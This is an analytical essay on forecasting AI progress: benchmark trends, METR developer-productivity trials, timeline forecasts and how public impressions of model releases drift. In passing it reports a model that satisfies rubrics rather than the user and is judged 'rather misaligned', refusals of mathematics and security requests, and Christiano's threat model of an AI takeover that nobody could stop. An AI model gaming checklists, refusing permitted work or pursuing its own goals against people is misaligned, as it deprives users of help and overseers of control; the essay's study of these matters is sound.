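GPT-6.2 Astra also set a record on TasteVal, a benchmark supposed to measure taste in choosing experiments, and its score was above the earlier trend. An OpenAI employee who writes as vie found the result shocking and no longer expects a lack of research taste to hold back recursive self-improvement. But thezvi suspects that TasteVal measures experimental design more than taste, and that the model might have seen some of the material beforehand. He adds that the writer Gwern has found serious problems with the test.

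The same model, Astra, got some of the worst reviews of the year for judgment. thezvi describes it as very high in intelligence and very low in wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. Every, a company whose 30-person team tests new models on its own work before release, called Astra a step back for writing and found that it stopped too early on long coding jobs. Nobody there who tried it switched back to it. However, a user who had spent two months on a mathematics project with Opus 5.5 said that Astra completed it.

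These reports suggest that a model can be good at mathematics without having equally good judgment. thezvi reports that Epoch AI rates Astra level with Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If general skill determined a model's judgment, users should find the two about equally sensible, but many don't. One user who likes Astra for coding rates it equal to the leading Claude models in intelligence but worse in judgment.

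User reports are weak evidence on their own. The comments thezvi collects don't come from a random sample of users, and they contradict each other. The user who prefers Astra for coding also praises how clearly it writes, while Every thought its writing had got worse. Some complaints may be about the models' manner rather than their judgment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the launch that the company has more work to do on making the new models nice to work with.

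Companies may not have to wait for skill to carry over, because they can make some kinds of judgment checkable. On the alignment part of GDPx, a benchmark of professional tasks, Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Knowing when to ask permission is part of good judgment at work, and a tester can write a rule to check for it.

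A rubric like Epoch's does something similar for a research plan. In principle, a developer could train a model on thousands of such rubrics. This would work best for requirements that people can write down in advance, and it would reward the model for satisfying the list instead of the person who wrote it. thezvi finds Astra rather misaligned despite its lead on GDPx, which suggests how different satisfying a list can be from satisfying a person.

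### What repeated tests would have to show

Someone could settle much of this by giving the same judgment tasks to each new generation of models for several years. The tasks would have to stay private, and those that models had mastered would have to stay in the set. Experts would grade a mix of model and human work without knowing which was which. Their grades on the human work would show how strict they were and how often they disagreed about good work.

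The test would also need checkable tasks from the same workplace, on which models start with about the same score. Epoch's collection is a good place to begin because it already contains both kinds of task. If scores on the two kinds rose together, skill would be carrying over. If models mastered coding and data analysis while their research plans barely improved, the people who expect a lasting gap would be right.

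Full transfer will be hard to distinguish from a lasting gap with a small set of tasks. Suppose scores on judgment tasks would rise 12 points a year under full transfer and 4 points a year under a lasting gap. Suppose also that a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that two models' scores on the same tasks correlate at 0.5. With 11 tasks, the rise from one model to the next would have a standard error of about 6 points.

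| Judgment tasks | Standard error of the rise | Difference between the predictions after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6 points | 1.3 standard errors | 2.7 standard errors |
| 44 | 3 points | 2.7 standard errors | 5.3 standard errors |

With 11 tasks, a year's results could easily fit both predictions. Using 44 tasks, or waiting two years, would usually be enough to tell them apart. Expert grading is expensive, which is one reason tests of judgment are much smaller than tests of coding.

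Even a large test of this kind would mostly measure whether experts like a piece of work when they see it. A better measure of a research direction is whether it succeeded. Testers could collect proposals from a period after a model's training data ends, wait until the results are known, and ask the model to pick the ones that succeeded without access to later information. They could then compare its picks with those of people who chose among the same proposals at the time. If the model did as well as those people, that would be much better evidence of research taste than TasteVal now provides.

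## Whether the remaining gaps will close soon

People who agree that today's models lack research taste can still disagree about whether models will have it by next winter. When a model fails at a task, a common reply is that models will be able to do it within a year. In 2026 that prediction was right surprisingly often, but it still needs evidence about how fast the gap is closing, and that evidence is much better for some gaps than for others.

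### Three kinds of gap

On many tests, models already succeed at some tasks, and the share they succeed at keeps rising, as it did in 2026 on the research requests that OpenAI tracks. Readers can use the rate of increase to estimate roughly when the remaining gap will close.

On other tests, models score at or near zero. A series of zeros doesn't show how fast models are improving, because they would score zero whether they were one small improvement or ten years away from success.

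Some skills, including research taste, have no good test, so forecasters have to measure something else, such as how much faster researchers say they work, and assume that the skill improves along with it.

We can forecast by extrapolation only when a score is rising. Someone who predicts that a gap will close "within a year" when the score is zero, or when no test exists for the skill, must be relying on something else, usually the fact that models have often beaten expectations. That is a reason to take the prediction seriously, but we can't use it to predict which gap will close next.

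### Extending a rising score

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions from experts in many academic fields. The best score on its text-only questions rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 61.4% in September 2026, or about 2.4 points a month. At that pace the score would pass 100% in early 2028, which is impossible, so a straight line in percentages is the wrong way to project it.

Forecasters often instead use *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. This scale has no upper or lower limit. On Epoch AI's logistic curve, log-odds rise in a straight line when ability grows steadily.

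A score of 13.4% has log-odds of −1.87, and a score of 61.4% has log-odds of 0.46. The log-odds therefore rose by 2.33 over about 20 months, or 0.12 a month. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, which is 1.73 higher than September's figure. At that rate, the best model should reach 90% about 15 months after September, in December 2027.

This forecast could be wrong if the answer key contains errors. If the key is wrong on 10% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 90%, and real models will get close to that score but stay below it. An error rate that high is quite possible, given how many faulty problems FrontierMath had. Some questions may also be much harder than the rest, in which case scores would rise quickly as models solved the easier ones and then level off.

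The table shows three forecasts that all pass through both of the known scores.

| Assumption | March 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Models can eventually answer every question | 76% | 90% |
| The answer key is wrong on 10% of questions | 74% | 84% |
| Models never solve 20% of the questions | 71% | 77% |

Two scores are too few to show which row is right, and by March the rows will still be only a few points apart. Anyone who needs to know whether models will reach 90% should therefore look at the questions models still miss, and have experts check the answer key, before extending the trend line further.

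A difference in tools could also make the comparison misleading. Suppose the September model could search the web, the early one couldn't, and searching added 8 points. Without search, the September model would score 53.4%, the pace would be 0.10 a month, and models without search would need about 21 months to reach 90%.

The forecaster's choice of which trend to extend can matter even more than these errors. The share of two-to-four-hour requests that OpenAI's agents finished rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, or by 0.15 a month in log-odds. If that rate continues, the share will reach 80% in about ten more months. The same calculation for four-to-eight-hour requests gives about 11 months.

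But the 80% time horizon fitted to the same four percentages rose only from 13 to 16 minutes. At that pace, reaching the middle of the two-to-four-hour range would take more than five years, compared with ten months in the other forecast from the same data.

The ten-month forecast is better for this question because it uses only tasks that OpenAI measured, while the five-year forecast depends on the much more fragile 80% horizon. But the trend behind the ten-month forecast can't continue indefinitely. The success rate is rising faster on the longer requests than on the shorter ones and would overtake it in about 14 months, which makes little sense. Any impossible requests would also limit how high the rate could go. Agents will probably do much better on these requests by late 2027, but reaching 80% is far from certain.

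### Scores near zero

FrontierMath Erdős is the clearest example of a gap that remains large. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose its 68 problems from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in September 2026, and the other four systems that Adamczewski and Bloom tested solved none.

These scores may be the start of a rise, but they are consistent with almost any date for solving half the set. Suppose an older model, released three months before Astra, has a true solve rate of 1% on such problems. Astra's odds of solving one are then about three times as high, and at that pace its successors would solve half the set about ten months after Astra. If the older model's true rate is 0.1%, the odds rose thirtyfold and successors would reach half in about three months. If it is 3%, nothing improved, and a model with that rate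 would still score zero on 68 problems about one time in eight.

Such a forecast can fail badly, as it would have on ARC-AGI-3. In June 2026, someone extending the slow rise in the benchmark's scores would have expected September's result to take most of a year.

Mathematics has produced other surprises this year. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported in January that, according to a new database, AI attempts on Erdős problems succeeded 1% to 2% of the time, mostly on easier problems. The mathematician Terence Tao thought moderately difficult ones might remain out of reach. In August, OpenAI announced ten new results from an internal version of Astra, which together resolved three Erdős problems. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other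 major problems without success and had solved no Millennium Prize problems "(yet)". These are seven famous problems, most still unsolved, each with a million-dollar prize.

Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that an internal OpenAI model has since solved one of the prize problems, and then several hundred other open problems. On 26 November, thezvi wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that is also on the prize list. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

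Models can do this and still solve only 3% of Bloom's set partly because of how Bloom chose the problems. Bloom picked difficult ones from those still open in August, which excluded everything AI had already solved. The 3% therefore can't be compared with January's 1% to 2%, and models have probably improved much more than the two figures suggest.

Announcements have the opposite bias. Adamczewski and Bloom, building on a lecture by Tao, point out that companies announce successes without saying how many problems they tried. Companies also often don't disclose how many attempts they made, what these cost or how much mathematicians helped. It can be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature. OpenAI said its ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 to find, but that figure covers only the problems it solved. Bloom's set has a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget, so its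 results include failures and show how often a model succeeds.

A new result also doesn't always mean a new ability. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about equal distances between points. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that a mathematician then got the publicly available GPT-5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. Perhaps nobody had asked the older model in the right way. But experts had expected the conjecture to be true, so someone who knew it was false could steer the model toward a disproof.

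Models are much further along on somewhat easier research mathematics. In October, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten problems that people had already solved in at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human input, and thirty experts graded the anonymised answers. The best system, an academic harness called ProofCouncil built on Astra, solved nine. Astra by itself solved seven for $36. Both solved two more than in the previous round, at a lower cost. With only ten problems and a new set each time, a gain of two could partly be luck, but it is consistent with the other results in mathematics this year.

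First Proof also found a gap in citation and writing that is closing more slowly. Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and reviewers gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers negative average scores for their writing. A correct proof can still be hard to learn from, and no program checks for that. This may be one reason models got better at proving theorems before they got better at explaining them.

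### Skills without a good measure

It is unclear how capable AI must become to do a company's research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They had been extrapolating METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and it may not correspond to any finite horizon. Even if forecasters knew exactly how fast the horizon was growing, they still wouldn't know when it would be long enough.

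They now prefer to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the uplift, so that no help counts as zero, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If engineers are 1.5 times as fast with AI, and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will be five times as fast after 18 months. If an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 20 instead of five, reaching it will take about 31 months. If engineers overestimate the present uplift and it is really 1.25, either date will be six months later.

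Uplift at least measures something close to the goal, but most estimates of it come from asking people how much faster they work. METR treated the answers from Anthropic's staff as very weak evidence, and the AI Futures Project said in comments on its grading of *AI 2027* that it wished it had better estimates.

Research taste is even harder to forecast, because there is no agreed unit for measuring it. A forecaster can invent one, for example by rating models on a scale from a typical researcher to the best in the company. Even if the ratings fall on a straight line, the line's position depends on the judgment of whoever rated the models.

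### How forecasters have done

Forecasts of test scores have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. The experts expected a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, but a model scored 33%. The gap is 1.1 in log-odds, or about nine months of progress at the rate scores have risen on Humanity's Last Exam.

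*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake and overestimated the pace of progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put actual progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and the group later raised its estimate to about 75%. An event that the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen in about mid-2029 at 65% of the pace, or in late 2028 at 75%.

These grades average several measures and partly depend on uplift estimates that later changed. The project published *AI 2027* before METR released its study showing that AI had slowed some developers down. The project later decided that its uplift estimate for early 2025 was too high, and that developers reached that level only in late 2025. It thought this might have made its grade unfairly harsh.

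Experts underestimated scores on a coding test, and *AI 2027* overestimated the overall pace of progress. Both errors are possible because a test score can rise quickly while the work it is supposed to represent changes slowly.

The AI Futures Project has also changed its forecasts a lot in a short time. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's earlier model had. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had pushed his dates back. By April he had moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the team moved its dates slightly earlier again. In November it announced that the intelligence explosion, a rapid runaway improvement in AI, looked likely in 2027 after all.

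Good forecasters change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, and the project is unusually open about its reasons. But if a forecast can move back several years and then forward again within twelve months, readers shouldn't treat the latest date as much more reliable than the previous ones.

People outside the project have also underestimated the pace of progress. In 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought fully automating AI research before 2028 would mostly require a large break from the trend. METR found that Anthropic doubled its pace, which may be such a break, but nobody knows yet. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, says his clearest mistake over the years was expecting progress to be slower than it was.

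### What forecasters expected in November 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two milestones. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

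| Forecaster | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| thezvi, November 2026 | SAR | Less than 50% in 2027 |
| Scott Alexander, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
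| FRI experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project's forecast of SAR assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Christiano's assumes that developers don't slow down.

The biggest reason the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts was METR's report, which implies that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, this speedup had less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of the project's model, which used Kokotajlo's settings. Eli Lifland's median forecast for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027.

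The team then tried several ways of turning METR's estimate into a date. Extending the trend in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI handles gave late 2027, and extending the uplift that staff report gave mid-2028. When the team ran its full model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

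Most of these dates fall within a year or so of each other, but they are not independent. Nearly all of them rest on figures from Anthropic, so if its staff overestimate how much AI helps, several dates will be wrong for the same reason. The February date also relies on the very few model runs that matched what happened, and those runs used combinations of settings that the team had considered unlikely. If a model assigned a 4% probability to something that then happened, its structure may be wrong, and filtering the runs can't fix that. Lifland and colleagues suggest some explanations for the miss but say they couldn't reach strong conclusions.

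Christiano reaches similar dates with much less modelling. He helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Speaking only for himself, Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk within 6 to 12 months. By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions people make today, and nobody could stop them. He adds that no quantitative model exists for this event, and that any number is a subjective opinion.

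According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), his estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year rests mainly on how well models now do on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and on METR's recent report.

Headline writers can easily mix up forecasts of superintelligence and forecasts of an AI takeover. A superintelligence forecast is about what AI will be able to do, while a takeover also depends on what AI tries to do and whether people can stop it. So a forecaster could expect superintelligence in 2027 and no takeover at all.

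Christiano and the AI Futures Project disagree less than their wording suggests. Christiano gives about a 33% chance that AI will be much better than people at almost everything by November 2027, a standard at least as demanding as TED-AI. The low end of the project's range for TED-AI is 35%, with a deadline about a month later.

thezvi's disagreement with the project is real but small. thezvi uses the same definition of SAR and accepts METR's evidence, but puts the chance in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He worries that people are starting to treat 2027 as the expected date instead of a serious possibility. But he also thinks anyone who gives superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance is making a clear mistake.

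METR's own uncertainty is enough to produce this difference, so two people could agree on every fact and still give probabilities on opposite sides of 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that SAR needs another 30 points on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index (nobody knows the real figure) and that the old pace was 15 points a year. At 1.9 times that pace, SAR would arrive in about November 2027. At 1.3 or 3 times, the ends of METR's range, it would arrive in April 2028 or June 2027.

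The FRI experts disagree much more deeply with the AI Futures Project. TED-AI must beat top experts, while FRI's version has to beat only a very good professional, so a stricter definition doesn't explain the FRI experts' later date. The project gives a substantial chance of reaching the harder milestone more than twenty years before that date.

The FRI experts' median date of 2050 for general AI assumes that it arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so their overall median would be later. FRI surveyed them in April and May, before METR's report and most of the year's mathematical results. A new survey might give earlier dates, but the whole gap is unlikely to disappear. The evidence from one company over one year can't settle the larger question of whether AI that helps with AI research will keep speeding that research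 up.

In other surveys, the definition of general AI does matter. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 update mentions one in which the experts' median date was either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. If the same people answered both questions, differences in evidence can't explain the 69-year gap.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He gives an even chance that it will then take less than ten years for AI to actually do half of all knowledge work. If the first happened in 2034 and the second ten years later, most offices would still have their human staff in 2040. People often combine these two events, but someone planning a career might care more about the second, while someone worried about losing control of AI should care about the first.

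He also gives a 25% chance that the capability itself arrives by 2027, so his uncertainty is wide. He calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of his biggest unknowns, because nobody knows whether progress would fizzle out or "go vertical" when a company has far more AI talent than computing power for experiments.

Naam objects to relying on benchmarks and wants forecasters to use companies' data on real work instead. Forecasters would still disagree, because OpenAI's data can support very different dates, but they would at least be arguing about the right tasks.

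### Delays without a technical limit

People could also deliberately slow progress, which Christiano and the AI Futures Project both want. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

A forecast that assumes no slowdown can seem more certain than it is. Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if companies carry on and 20% if they slow down, and a slowdown has a one-in-three chance. The overall chance is about 47%. Two people who agree completely about the technology could give quite different dates because one of them thinks politicians are more likely to bring about a slowdown.

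Such forecasts are also hard to grade. If companies pause for six months and SAR doesn't arrive in 2027, the AI Futures Project can fairly say its condition wasn't met, and critics can just as fairly say SAR wouldn't have arrived that year even without the pause.

Shortages of chips and electricity could slow progress even if nobody wants it to. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028. It might hold back AI more than he expects if better algorithms depend on large experiments. METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but that period ends before 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing power will become more expensive as models get smarter, because companies will pay more for a chip that can do more valuable work. Research would then compete with paying customers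 for chips.

If companies withhold releases but keep training, the public record could look flat for months while their internal models keep improving. While Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public, for example, it could still use the model for its own research. A pause in training would slow both research and releases.

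## How new releases change what people believe

Most people judge AI by the products they can try, and even daily users can be wrong about how much those products help. METR found an example of this in early 2025 in a randomized trial with programmers who knew their own work very well.

### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers from open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

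Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each job. The trial covered 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of the time. Because they listed the jobs before the coin toss, AI couldn't make them look more productive by producing longer code or splitting one job into several.

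The next table applies the results to a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

After doing the work, the developers changed their estimate by only four minutes, and it was still 39 minutes too low. The measured figure is uncertain (its confidence interval runs from 102 to 139 minutes), but even the low end is far above what anyone had expected.

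The error may be so large partly because nobody does the same job twice. Each developer had about 15 jobs and did roughly half of them with AI. If jobs typically differ in length by a factor of two, the two halves would differ by about 40% by luck, so no developer could reliably notice a 19% slowdown by comparing them. The researchers could detect it only by combining everyone's jobs and adjusting for how hard each one looked beforehand.

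That explains why the developers didn't notice the slowdown, but not why they thought AI had made them faster. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, said it doesn't fully answer this question. METR later ran an AI agent on a few of the trial's tasks and found that its code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Developers may have remembered how quickly they got working code but not how long they spent cleaning it up.

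The trial was small, and the setting was hard for AI. The projects had strict standards, the developers already knew the code, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results don't imply AI is useless in other settings, or that later models would fail in this one.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten developers from the first and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

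METR (2026) called these figures an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

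A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers keep even a few jobs out of it. Suppose a developer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 60% on the other two. The true saving is 16%, but if the developer keeps those two jobs out of the trial, METR measures 5%.

Time had also become harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thought AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to correct for the missing jobs and people, and arrived at a 20% speed-up. That figure was based on values deliberately chosen to favour AI and wasn't offered as a best guess.

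Online, the numbers spread further than the caveats. A blog post, *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), complained of claims that the new research showed an 18% productivity boost. Even without the selection problem, that figure would apply only to the ten returning developers. Many people still remembered only the original slowdown. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* was written by someone who had only just come across the February update, but who assumed readers knew of the 2025 result because "it was all over the place".

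METR has since tried a design that avoids these problems. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had the same job, speeding up a script that trains a model, so nobody could hold back a job. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June, so nobody had to work without AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This comparison doesn't rely on how productive people feel. However, it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and one task with an easily measured result may not represent research in general.

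### Four releases and their reputations

The reception of new models has been a poor guide to how much they improved on their predecessors.

| Release | What people said | What measurements showed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Many called it a disappointment | Close to the existing trend |
| Coding agents, November 2025 | Their reputation rose over the holidays | Claude Opus 4.5 slightly behind the trend in time horizons |
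| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Anthropic called it too dangerous to release | Above the trend, especially in computer security |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Many users disliked it | Near the top of the main indexes |

OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a time horizon of 121 minutes. Doubling every 131 days from there would have brought the horizon to about 220 minutes by GPT-5's release, and METR measured 214 minutes for GPT-5. Doubling every 89 days, METR's faster estimate, would have brought it to about 290 minutes, which is still well inside the confidence interval for GPT-5.

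The name GPT-5 may have led people to expect a bigger improvement. The model's horizon was about 60 times as long as that of the original GPT-4, but less than twice as long as o3's, so someone who had tried every model in between had already seen most of the improvement. METR's slowdown result, in the news since July, may also have made people more willing to believe that progress had stalled. Yet METR's progress report for June to August said that AI's ability to work autonomously might recently have advanced even faster than the long-term trend.

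**The November agents.** Opinion of these agents improved after their release, as Willison and others tried them on harder projects over the December holidays. But developers had started changing their habits before November. METR saw agent use grow throughout 2025, and technical workers it surveyed in early 2026 had used agents for seven months on average. The new models probably strengthened this shift, and the holidays gave many people time to notice it.

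**Claude Mythos.** In April 2026, most people had to form an opinion of Mythos without using it. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute supported Anthropic's claim that the model had unusual security skills, but they didn't show how dangerous a public release would be. Fable 5, the version released in June, refused security work, so ordinary users could judge almost everything about the model except the security skills it was famous for.

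OpenAI researcher Noam Brown promoted GPT-6.2 Astra as a $20-a-month model that surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. It is level with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index and scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, up from 62.7% for September's Astra. But most early user feedback was negative, often because the model misinterpreted what people wanted.

Both can be true, because benchmark tasks are specified precisely and a busy user's requests often aren't. People with very hard, well-defined problems in mathematics and science were among Astra's strongest supporters. One user refused to work with OpenAI's coding agent directly but let Claude delegate work to it, which worked fine. Another found Astra almost unusable for mathematics because it refused requests, until an update fixed the problem. Updates can therefore make early impressions out of date.

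### Why impressions drift

Users also get used to new abilities quickly. Fable 5 struck Willison as a turning point, but five months later, in November, he wrote that he now expected any frontier model to be at least that capable.

Suppose the best model improves by 15 points a year and users expect whatever the best model could do six months ago. Every new model will then beat their expectations by 7.5 points, so they will never feel more impressed than before, even though the models keep getting better. If the pace doubled, they would be more impressed for a while and then get used to that too. Users whose expectations come from bold forecasts can be disappointed even when progress is on trend.

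News coverage, by contrast, treats each change of leader as an event. PYMNTS introduced Fable 5.2's lead on the Intelligence Index with "The frontier changed hands again this week." A reader who sees that sentence every few weeks may reasonably think that progress comes in jumps, although steady growth would produce the same headlines.

Companies also influence which results the public hears about by choosing which benchmarks to publish and which research successes to announce. Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* reports that an OpenAI team used about $15 million to $20 million worth of computing power on a mathematics problem with a $1 million prize. The team had heard false rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. The attempt succeeded, and OpenAI announced it. If it had failed, the public might never have known about it.

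Experts and the public often use different products as well. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, and that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. The article also covers Meta's Muse Ember, a very cheap model for repetitive tasks. A security researcher with access to GPT-6 Cyber and an office worker whose software runs on a cheap model could disagree completely about what "AI" can do, even if both describe their own experience accurately.

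### What surveys can show

Surveys can track how such beliefs change over time, but not how accurate they are. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. It asked how much AI increased the value of their work at each of three dates.

| Date | Median answer |
|---|---|
| March 2025, from memory | 1.3 times the value |
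| March 2026 | 2 times |
| March 2027, forecast | 2.5 times |

Respondents thought the benefit had grown a lot over the previous year and expected it to grow more slowly over the next. They made those forecasts before Fable 5 came out.

METR asked about value because people can use AI to speed up work that wasn't worth doing. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project. When METR asked about speed instead, the median answer was three times as fast.

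The answers for March 2025 are close to what the developers in METR's trial believed at about that time, which was that they took 20% less time with AI, or worked 1.25 times as fast. Their measured speed was 0.84 times normal, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated their speed by the same factor a year later, they were really working about 2 times as fast, not 3. That would still be a very large improvement, but nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same, and the two groups did different work.

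METR found other reasons to doubt the reported gains. It looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see the finished work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, although METR notes that they could also have over-corrected, or have had work that suited AI less well.

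The survey can't link the change in opinion to a particular release, because GPT-5, the November agents and Opus 4.6 all came out between March 2025 and March 2026. Respondents also gave the first figure from memory. They don't represent the public, or even technical workers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and other respondents came from its staff's networks.

Even with a good national poll, it would be hard to isolate the effect of one release. With 1,000 people in each of two polls, an answer has to move by more than about four percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The four largest US developers released about one model a week in 2026, so several other models would usually come out between the two polls. Pollsters could attribute a change more easily if they surveyed the same people shortly before and after a major release and also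 asked which models those people had used.

### The case that the summer was hype

Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily M. Bender, who directs a computational linguistics laboratory at the University of Washington, argued in a September essay for MIT Technology Review that companies misled the public in the summer of 2026. Bianet published the essay in Turkish as *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*.

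Gebru and Bender describe a pattern in which a company makes a dramatic announcement and the press repeats it excitedly. Experts later find that the truth is much less impressive, but the experts' findings get far less attention. Examples include Anthropic's claim that Mythos was better than most security experts at finding software flaws, and the mathematical results from Anthropic and OpenAI. Gebru and Bender say mathematicians were at first stunned by the problems OpenAI said Astra had solved, but later realised that the results were less new than they had seemed, and some accused the company of plagiarism.

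Gebru and Bender also argue that companies concentrate on mathematics and programming for two reasons. People regard both as great achievements of the human mind, so success in them makes a product look generally intelligent. Both have answers that a program can check, which lets companies tune their systems without paying people to label every output. Researchers who expect models to keep improving quickly often make the same point about checkable tasks.

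Gebru and Bender also argue that people who blame "rogue models" for OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face may stop asking why OpenAI failed to take basic precautions. They say talk of superintelligence also draws attention away from present harms, such as the pollution and higher electricity bills that data centres cause. They want policymakers to take their time and consult independent experts.

Many mathematicians share part of this view. Futurism's *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to "Believe the Hype" About AI* describes the Leiden Declaration, which says the technology industry has "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what its products can do. Leslie Ann Goldberg, who signed it and heads computer science at the University of Oxford, warned in a separate statement that AI can produce incorrect arguments that are hard to tell apart from real proofs.

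### What later tests allow in reply

Independent tests make it hard to dismiss the summer's progress as marketing. In October's First Proof test, the best system solved nine of ten research problems. The organisers chose the problems and counted the failures, so no company could show only its successes. But the problems already had human solutions, so the test can't show that AI makes original discoveries.

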